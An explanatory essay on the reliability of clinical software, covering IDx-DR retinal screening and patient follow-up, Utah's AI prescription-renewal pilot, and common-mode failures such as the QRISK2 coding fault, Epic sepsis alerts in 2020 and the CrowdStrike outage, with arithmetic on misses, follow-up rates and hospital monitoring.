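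An eye specialist reading the images may notice other diseases that the software misses, and the software's sensitivity does not measure this loss. The software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or wasting that can point to macular degeneration. It was not designed to find these conditions, and Abràmoff and colleagues stress that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. They estimate that about two of the 819 patients may have had glaucoma and would have gone home without a referral.

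### The protections that remain

When no clinician checks the result, IDx-DR loses one of the protections in the loose-coupling argument but keeps several others. Retinopathy usually develops over years, so most decisions can wait. The test can be repeated, and an eye specialist examines every patient who tests positive and attends the referral. The 65 patients with false positives in the trial would have had an unnecessary appointment, but the specialist could have ruled out the disease before anyone treated them.

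This protection applies only to positive results. In the trial, 29% of results were positive and would have led to a specialist's examination. The other 71% were negative and might have gone unchecked until the next screening.

How much the next screening helps depends on whether the software repeats its errors. Suppose that 200 of a hypothetical clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease. With a sensitivity of 87%, the software finds 174 of them and misses 26. If its errors in successive years are independent, it will miss about 3 of the 26 again the next year (26 × 0.13). If it always misses the disease in the same eyes, it will miss all 26 again.

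| How many of the 26 return | Errors in the second year | Cases still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | Independent | 3 |
| **All** | Ten patients' eyes always fool the software; errors on the rest are independent | 11 |
| **All** | The same eyes always fool the software | 26 |
| **66%** | Independent | 11 |

In the second row, the software misses 16 of the other 190 patients in the first year, or 8.4%. If it misses the same share of those 16 again, that adds about one case to the ten permanent ones.

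The trial tested each patient once, so it cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Some causes of error, such as poor focus or a badly aimed camera, would change from year to year. But if the only damage lies outside the area that the camera covers, a second set of photographs will miss it too. The trial's software missed mainly moderate cases, and a case missed this year will probably become easier to detect as the disease gets worse. That makes 26 permanent misses unlikely, but patients whose disease is found only after it has advanced lose some of the benefit of screening.

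A clinic could reduce its dependence on a single program by occasionally using a different method, such as a human reader every few years. Lengthening the interval between screenings increases that dependence, because a patient with a false negative waits longer for the next one. The English screening programme moved from yearly to two-yearly invitations for some patients in October 2023.

### How many patients return

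The last row of the table assumes that errors are independent and that only 66% of the missed patients come back. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure as the share of American adults with diabetes who have a yearly eye examination. About nine of the 26 would stay away, and the software would miss two of those who returned. Poor attendance alone can therefore do as much harm as ten eyes that the software always misreads.

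Attendance matters even more after a positive result. Bonilla-Escobar and colleagues studied 3,121 examinations at primary-care clinics in Pennsylvania between 2017 and 2019 that ended with advice to see an eye-care provider. Only 32.3% led to a visit within six months, and even when the photographs showed proliferative disease, 42.7% did. Ophthalmologists had read the photographs, so patients were not reacting to a computer's diagnosis. The researchers may have missed some visits to outside clinics, and they cite other programmes with follow-up rates from 30% to 75%.

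At a follow-up rate of 32.3%, only 56 of the invented clinic's 174 patients with a correct positive result would see a specialist in time, and 118 would not. Even at 75%, 44 would not, which is more than the 26 whom the software missed. A better algorithm would help the patients who miss follow-up very little, because their results were already correct.

Autonomy can improve attendance because the patient can learn the result before leaving the clinic. A randomised trial in Rwanda tested this with 275 participants whom the software had flagged. Some heard the result at once, while others received advice only after a human had graded their photographs. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second attended their referral, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In a non-randomised study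 in Pennsylvania, patients whom staff contacted by the next day were also more likely to attend than those whom nobody contacted.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes another randomised trial, which offered IDx-DR to diabetes clinic patients under 22, younger than those for whom the FDA had authorised it. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that all 81 patients in the software group had an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the group that had to visit an eye specialist. Of the 25 patients whom the software referred to a specialist, 16 (64%) went. The 64% and the 22% are not strictly comparable, because the referred patients already knew that something might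 be wrong.

Rahmati and colleagues pooled this trial with five other studies and found that AI raised the odds of attending by 89% (odds ratio 1.89). That average is hard to interpret because it is lower than the odds ratios for both adults (2.75) and young people (11.06). Some of the studies also measured attendance at the first screening, while others measured attendance after a referral. The Rwandan trial is more informative because it changed little except when patients heard the result.

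### Eight systems on the same photographs

Accuracy varies greatly between retinal systems. In 2025, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared systems on 1.2 million photographs from the screening programme in North East London, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They invited 25 manufacturers to submit their software, and eight did. Digital Diagnostics was invited, but IDx-DR did not take part. The researchers compared each system's results with the programme's final human grade. The results for four of the eight systems show how widely accuracy varied.

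| System | Referable cases detected | Proliferative cases detected | All screenings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NEC** | 98.7% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| **EyeArt** | 98.2% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| **MONA** | 84.2% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| **Retmarker** | 83.7% | 97.7% | 32.7% |

NEC's software missed the fewest cases but flagged almost three-quarters of all screenings, so it would have saved human graders little work. MONA's software flagged less than a quarter but missed about one referable case in six. All eight systems detected at least 95.8% of proliferative cases. As in the IDx-DR trial, most missed cases were less severe, and here they were mainly mild retinopathy with signs of disease near the centre of the retina.

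Most missed cases were not urgent. Among 18,887 referable cases in patients with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that needed an urgent referral. Also counting anyone with poor eye chart results as positive raised the lowest detection rate among the eight systems from 84% to 87%. An eye chart is inexpensive, and it provides an independent check because it does not depend on the photographs.

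Rudnicka and colleagues propose using the software to sort patients before human grading. People would still read every set of photographs it flags, but a negative result would end the process until the patient's next invitation. The existing programme already seldom reviews negative results. A second person checks only 10% of the cases in which the first grader sees no retinopathy, so for the other 90% the software would replace one person's unchecked opinion.

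### Less time, or no second look

Automated insulin delivery is much more tightly coupled. A sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes estimates their glucose level, typically every five minutes, and a program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. At that rate the sensor produces 288 readings a day, too many for a clinician to review. The program can stop the pump, but it cannot remove the insulin already in the body, which keeps lowering glucose for hours. An overdose can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness before a clinician knows about it.

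Designers therefore build in buffers. The pump has a maximum dose and can suspend delivery when glucose is falling, an alarm warns the wearer, and the wearer can eat sugar. Several of these buffers rely on the same sensor. If it reads too high, the program may deliver too much insulin while the alarm stays silent, which is a common-mode failure. A finger-prick test would reveal the error, but the wearer may have no reason to do one.

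Tight coupling alone does not justify rejecting automated insulin delivery. Randomised trials have generally found that these systems keep glucose within its target range for more of the day than the treatments they replace. Without the software, the wearer would have to choose doses of the same fast-acting insulin, including before going to sleep. The drug and the disease create most of the time pressure, so it would remain without the software.

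A mistake on a chest X-ray usually leaves more time for correction, although a correction the next day could be too late for a patient with a collapsed lung. There may also be no second look to catch the mistake. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to issue reports on X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others, so a person checks any false alarm, as in retinal screening. A missed tumour may go unchecked because a person who had an X-ray for a cough has no appointment for another one next year. The doctor may order a scan if the cough continues, but the normal report is a reason not to.

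Hospitals can have radiologists audit a random sample of the automatic reports, but a small sample will miss most of the errors. Suppose the software issues 10,000 normal reports and 20 are wrong. Radiologists who audit 5% of them would read 500 reports and find, on average, one of the 20 errors. That might help the hospital notice that the software is getting worse, but the other 19 patients would still have a wrong report.

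### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the software as an autonomous agent for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State officials have since reported removing one drug from the list.

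ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes software that can renew prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity on a website, and a chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send the order to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a doctor. Renewals may be for 30, 60 or 90 days, but the software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

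When the pilot began, doctors reviewed every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. In July the company expected to move to full automation soon, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found doctors still reviewing the renewals seven months after the launch. The results of the first five months therefore describe software supervised by doctors. The table converts the published percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

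| Software's recommendation | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Renew (720)** | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the software | 43 |
| | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| **Send to a doctor (280)** | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| | Doctor thought the software too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure favors the software, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. But a doctor's wanting more information does not mean that the renewal would have been harmful. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to its medical board, says that doctors agreed with the software as often as they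 agreed with one another.

Agreement between the doctors and the software is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctors judged each request on information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new medicine and the chatbot does not ask the right question, both the software and the doctor may approve a dangerous combination. The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

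By about April, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the first phase covers only 250 patients, too few to rule out rare incidents. If the software makes a serious error with probability p for each patient, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is still 5% when p is 1.2%. Seeing no serious errors in 250 patients is therefore compatible with a rate of about one in 80 patients. Another 1,000 patients without a serious error would lower this upper limit to about one in 400.

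Accounts of the next phase differ. Healthesystems says that the contract requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. Doctors who read every decision within a day or two can still call a patient whose renewal was a mistake, but with a 10% sample they would miss most of these patients.

How loosely the process is coupled depends on the drug and on what has changed since the original prescription. A patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years can probably continue safely for another month, and a pharmacist still handles the order. If the patient's kidneys have begun to fail or she has become pregnant, the same tablet may be dangerous. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement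 only afterwards. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment, including checks for side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) also called for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, is concerned that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic is accountable if an error injures a patient, and that a company may make large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has already discussed one such change, telling Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more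 renewals because doctors had judged 31% of its referrals to them too cautious. Fewer unnecessary referrals would save time, but the software could also approve some requests that a doctor should have seen. Utah's AI office says it is in no hurry to make the software less cautious.

Utah has set explicit standards for another company, Legion. Its software must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests, which they review before the pharmacy receives them, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic's early results would fail the first test. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's programme also included pilots with Nolla and August AI.

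### The case for removing the reader

Supporters of autonomous systems argue that the usual alternative is no examination. Clinics can place a camera where no eye specialist works, and some patients who would never have made a separate appointment will have a test during a routine visit. Rahmati and colleagues report that at Johns Hopkins in 2021, 54.5% of patients with diabetes had an eye screening at the primary-care sites that used IDx-DR, compared with 40.3% at sites that did not.

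Higher attendance could outweigh the software's errors. In a group of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, a clinic would find 81 cases if 40.3% attended and the examiner never made a mistake. It would find 95 if 54.5% attended and the software detected 87% of cases. The software would find more cases than the perfect examiner as long as its sensitivity was above 74% (40.3 ÷ 54.5). This assumes that people with and without the disease are equally likely to attend, and that the software caused the whole difference in attendance. The Johns Hopkins sites were not randomly assigned, so the true benefit could be smaller.

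Doctronic makes a similar argument about prescriptions. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says that people not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even if these figures are too high, waiting for a doctor can be dangerous for someone who has run out of heart tablets. But the state's spring update contained no robust evidence of benefit, because the state planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

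The evidence for retinal software is stronger but also incomplete. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of it concerns accuracy rather than patient outcomes. A test saves someone's sight only if treatment follows, and a negative result could persuade a patient to skip the full eye examination that would have found glaucoma. Software can also repeat the same error in every clinic that uses it, whereas separate human readers make more varied mistakes.

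So far, relatively few patients have been exposed to the benefits or risks. IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have installed it, but fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes in a US analysis covering 2019 to 2023 had any AI-based eye screening, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. Clinics that use it could gain more from booking specialist appointments before patients with positive results go home than from a modest improvement in the algorithm. In the invented clinic, raising follow-up from 32% to 50% would bring another 31 patients to a specialist, compared with the 26 patients the software misses.

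## Can one faulty tool harm many patients at once?

Patients are loosely coupled to one another, so if a program misreads one woman's retina, it does not cause an error in the next patient's result. But the program and every copy of it in other clinics may misread other patients' retinas for the same reason.

### Why this is not a cascade

In a cascade, each failure causes the next. When a power line fails, for example, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail too. In a common-mode failure, one fault affects every part directly. Two hospitals that share no patients, staff or equipment can recommend the same wrong dose on the same day because they run the same faulty software. Engineers can stop a cascade by separating the parts, but separation does not help when all the parts already contain the fault.

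Perrow's coupling axis does not capture this danger because his tests for loose coupling concern how a disturbance spreads, and a common-mode fault does not need to spread. *Accidents, Normal* lists common-mode connections as a mark of complexity instead. Hospitals that run the same model can therefore be loosely coupled to each other by all of his tests and still fail together.

Perrow came close to this point when reflecting on the year-2000 computer problem. Many programs stored the year as two digits, and people feared widespread failures when 1999 ended. Some cash machines, credit card systems and power plants failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow was very reassured to conclude that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which are tightly coupled internally but may be only loosely coupled to other systems.

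Only part of that reassurance applies to clinical software. The two-digit year was a common-mode fault, and loose coupling kept the failures from combining but did not remove the fault from any program. Perrow also credits the extensive repairs beforehand and the people watching for trouble. People could prepare because they knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, but a hospital with a hidden fault in its risk model knows neither.

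Sharing a tool does not necessarily increase the average harm. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own tool, and each tool has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that harms ten patients. In a typical year, about ten tools will develop faults and harm about 100 patients in total, and the total will rarely exceed 200. If all 1,000 hospitals share one tool with the same 1% chance, it will harm nobody in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 patients in the remaining year. The average is still 100 a year. A shared tool may even be safer, because its maker can spend more on testing and can repair every copy at once. But, as with the faulty dose table in computerised order entry, hospitals can learn little about the year with the fault from the years without one.

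### Sepsis alerts in the first pandemic wave

In early 2020, many hospitals using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model faced the same sudden change in their patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems before and after each system's first case of COVID-19, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

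| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients in the 24 hospitals** | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| **Alerts per day** | 953 | 1,363 |
| **Share of patients with an alert** | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but probably not all of it. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect new or sicker patients, or a model that performed poorly with COVID-19.

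The last possibility is an example of dataset shift, a change in patients or practice that makes a model's training data a poor guide to current cases. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Even if the alerts were correct, 43% more of them could have burdened staff who were already stretched. The alerts also prompted routines that hospitals had designed for bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with a virus.

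The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses had reported too many of them. The hospital could do this because its staff could recognise and treat sepsis without the alerts. The pandemic also affected the other hospitals that used the model, but each could turn off its own alerts without coordinating with the rest.

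The pause was a sensible response to a visible problem, though nobody has shown whether it helped or harmed patients with sepsis. It also depended on the pandemic making the alarm sound more often, because nurses would have had much less reason to complain if the alarm had gone quiet.

### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Doctors use it to help decide who should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In April 2016 the company TPP discovered that the version built into SystmOne, its record software for general practices in England, was producing wrong scores.

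The QRISK2 formula was sound. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing and others had been matched wrongly between QRISK2's coding system and SystmOne's. According to an NHS letter published by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, the error arose when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the history themselves got a correct score. Automatic entry saved typing, but it also removed a step in which a doctor might have noticed a missing diagnosis.

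The fault dated back to 2009 and affected between 260,000 and 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices. That is roughly 100 patients per practice over seven years, or little more than one a month, and most of the errors were small, so a doctor would have had almost no chance of seeing a pattern. Other versions of QRISK2, including the one on the web, worked correctly throughout. Entering the same patient in the faulty version and a working one could have revealed the error, but doctors had no reason to calculate the score twice.

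The fault took some time to correct after it was discovered. Management in Practice reports that the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), learned of it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. TPP then disabled the calculator on the agency's instructions, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. The company had repaired it by 9 June.

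Repairing the software did not correct the scores already in patients' records. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) describes how practices received lists of affected patients, including people who had since moved to a practice with different software. Doctors reviewed the records and contacted patients whose treatment might need to change. TPP paid practices £6.50 per patient for this work, which would total about £1.7 million if practices claimed for everyone. Practices had until 31 October 2017, 18 months after TPP found the fault, to start any new treatment.

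A doctor could recalculate a score and start or stop a statin, but could not undo a heart attack that a statin might have prevented in 2012. TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold because of the error, and the MHRA (2016) described the overall risk as low. Both assessments were made before practices had finished their reviews, and neither was a count of patients who had a heart attack after receiving too low a score.

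### How many women missed a breast screening?

The software that invites women in England to breast screening arranges appointments and does not advise clinicians, so it is not decision support, but its history shows how hard it can be to establish what a shared system has done. On 2 May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that about 450,000 women had missed their final invitation since 2009. *Public awareness of and responses to media coverage of invitation errors* quotes his estimate that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. Two inquiries later that year, Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) and the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), reached different conclusions.

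| Account | Women who missed an invitation | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Health secretary** | About 450,000 | A "computer algorithm failure" |
| **Public Health England** | More than 120,000 | The written age limit did not match the software |
| **Independent Breast Screening Review** | About 5,000 | Staff errors in using awkward software, and an algorithm that did not fit how clinics invited women |

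The dispute was largely about what the programme had promised. Since the 1980s it had chosen women by their calendar year of birth. After it raised the upper age limit for screening from 64 to 70, a change that reached all of England by 2009, it sent the last invitation in the year a woman turned 68, 69 or 70. A document from November 2013 stated that women should receive invitations every 36 months until they reached 71. A woman invited early in the year she turned 68 might still be 67, and so would be 70 when 36 months had passed. The new wording entitled her to another invitation, which the programme's usual practice did not provide.

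The independent review found no sign that anyone had intended to change the policy, and concluded that the new wording was a mistake. On that view, most of the women had received every invitation the programme had meant to send. The review also criticised officials for applying the 2013 wording to women who were due for screening as early as 2009. The failure lasted nine years by Hunt's account but a little over four if counted from the date of the document, and it may not have affected most of the women at all. The review's conclusion is more convincing, because the clinics' own letters had told women that routine invitations stopped at 70.

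Public Health England, the agency that advised on screening and ran some of its software, found the discrepancy through an analysis of women's ages that it ordered in October 2017 and received in January 2018. It first suspected that the cause was AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages. For the trial, programmers had added code that suspended some women's invitations for three years. The programme later introduced a failsafe to find women who had missed an invitation, but the trial code stopped it from working for some of them. Perrow would call this an unplanned interaction, because the trial code was doing what its designers intended.

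The trial's investigators soon noticed that the agency and the invitation software used different definitions of age, according to minutes published by the University of Oxford. Their explanation was available before Hunt's announcement, but he was advised that the algorithm was at fault.

The programme offered catch-up screening, which could still find a cancer, but only after it had had more time to grow. *The National Breast Screening Incident 2018* (Potterton, Lowes and colleagues, 2019) reports that 1,057 women attended at one service, in Gateshead, and 19 had cancer. These cases do not measure the harm from missed invitations, because screening any large group of women in their seventies will find some cancers, including some that would never have made the women ill.

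The announcement also made many women anxious until they had their catch-up results, although most had probably missed nothing, and clinic staff had to work evenings and weekends to see them. A central authority that can correct a shared error at every site can also cause widespread alarm if it misunderstands the error.

### The same wrong target in many products

Some shared errors come from a decision about what the model should predict. The best-known example is the American care-management algorithm, discussed earlier, that used cost as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) exposed the problem by comparing patients' scores with their recorded illnesses at a large teaching hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised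 the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The records covered 2013 to 2015, so the error lasted at least that long. By industry estimates, health systems used tools of this kind to score about 200 million Americans a year, though this is the number scored, not the number harmed. The maker worked with the researchers on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Health systems could use such a version to select later patients, but it could not give earlier patients the care they had missed.

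*Unsafe at any AUC* notes that the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that choosing to predict cost concealed it. Buying a different product might not have helped, because a competitor's model that also predicted cost would probably have had the same flaw. Products with different code and makers can still share an assumption, so a hospital that uses one to check another gets a less independent check than it expects.

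### A failure that nobody could miss

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet scans detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals with Epic's record software, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including access to records, medical scans and fetal monitoring.

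This was also a common-mode failure, since the update crashed each computer directly rather than one crash causing another. But staff knew at once that something was wrong, and they could turn to paper records, telephone the laboratory or postpone an operation. Most of the disruptions the researchers could time ended within six hours, although about 8% lasted more than two days. The scans could not show whether staff had worked around a failure, or whether any patient came to harm.

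Hospitals needed slack to cope with the outage, but the outage also reduced the slack they had. Technicians had to repair each affected computer by hand, and Tully and colleagues cite evidence that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their systems and make more errors when they do. A hospital that loses its scanner can normally send patients to a nearby hospital, but this is much harder if a shared outage has cut both off from their records. Common-mode failure can thus weaken the loose coupling between hospitals even though it does not spread from one to another.

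### Slack helps only after someone notices

The QRISK2 error and the CrowdStrike outage are almost opposites in how much time they left for correction. A simple subtraction shows why more time did not always give more protection:

**Time to spare = time until harm is irreversible − time to notice − time to correct**

| Failure | Time to notice | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| **CrowdStrike outage** | Almost none | Hours at most hospitals, days at some |
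| **Sepsis alerts at Michigan** | Less than four weeks | Very little, because the hospital could pause them |
| **QRISK2 in SystmOne** | Up to seven years | About two months for the software, up to 18 months for patients |

Heart disease usually develops over many years, and a decision about statins can wait a few weeks. Few decisions in medicine are more loosely coupled by Perrow's tests. But if a patient received too low a risk score in 2009 and had a heart attack in 2014, the five years were no help, because nobody knew the score was wrong. Staff in the CrowdStrike outage had far less time, but they could use nearly all of it because they knew almost at once that something had failed.

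How soon a hospital can notice an error depends partly on how soon it learns its patients' outcomes. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of four clinical AI systems, found that outcomes were usually available within hours or days in acute care but took weeks in diagnosis and imaging. For a ten-year risk score, the wait could be ten years. A hospital can check such a tool sooner by running invented patient records with known correct scores through the installed software. This test would have exposed the QRISK2 error on the first day if the records had included the affected codes.

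### What hospitals monitor now

Most American hospitals with predictive models report some monitoring of them, but it is far from complete. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of hospitals with such models in their record systems. It found that 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation, and 58% did so for most or all of them. Another 18% did not know, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

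*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but a slightly wider group of hospitals, and found that 53% monitored most or all of their models after installation. About a third did not check most of their models locally for accuracy, for bias or through later monitoring. These figures may overstate how well hospitals watch their tools, because a hospital that evaluated its models once could give the same answer as one that checks them every week.

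Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share using generative AI more than doubled in a year to 77%. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% used some from the company that supplied their record system. Hospitals with the same supplier may therefore use models with the same faults.

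More recent evidence on monitoring is thinner. In UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of just over two dozen health-system leaders found significant gaps in how their organisations validated AI and measured its success. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few direct studies of monitoring in live use. Most of these came from rich countries, and many were in radiology. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification that covers monitoring, but it is voluntary, according to HIT Consultant.

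Even careful monitoring at one hospital can fail to detect a shared fault. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of cases, and a faulty update raises this to 12%. A hospital with 100 cases a year would expect 10 misses and see about 12. Chance typically moves the count by about 3 (√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9)), so the hospital would have no reason to suspect the update. If 400 such hospitals pooled their results, they would expect 4,000 misses and see about 4,800. Chance would typically move that total by only about 60, so the fault would be obvious.

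The supplier of a shared model is often best placed to pool results, though a regulator or a group of hospitals could also do it. Whoever does it would have to choose the right outcome to compare, since pooled cost figures would not have revealed the care-management algorithm's bias.
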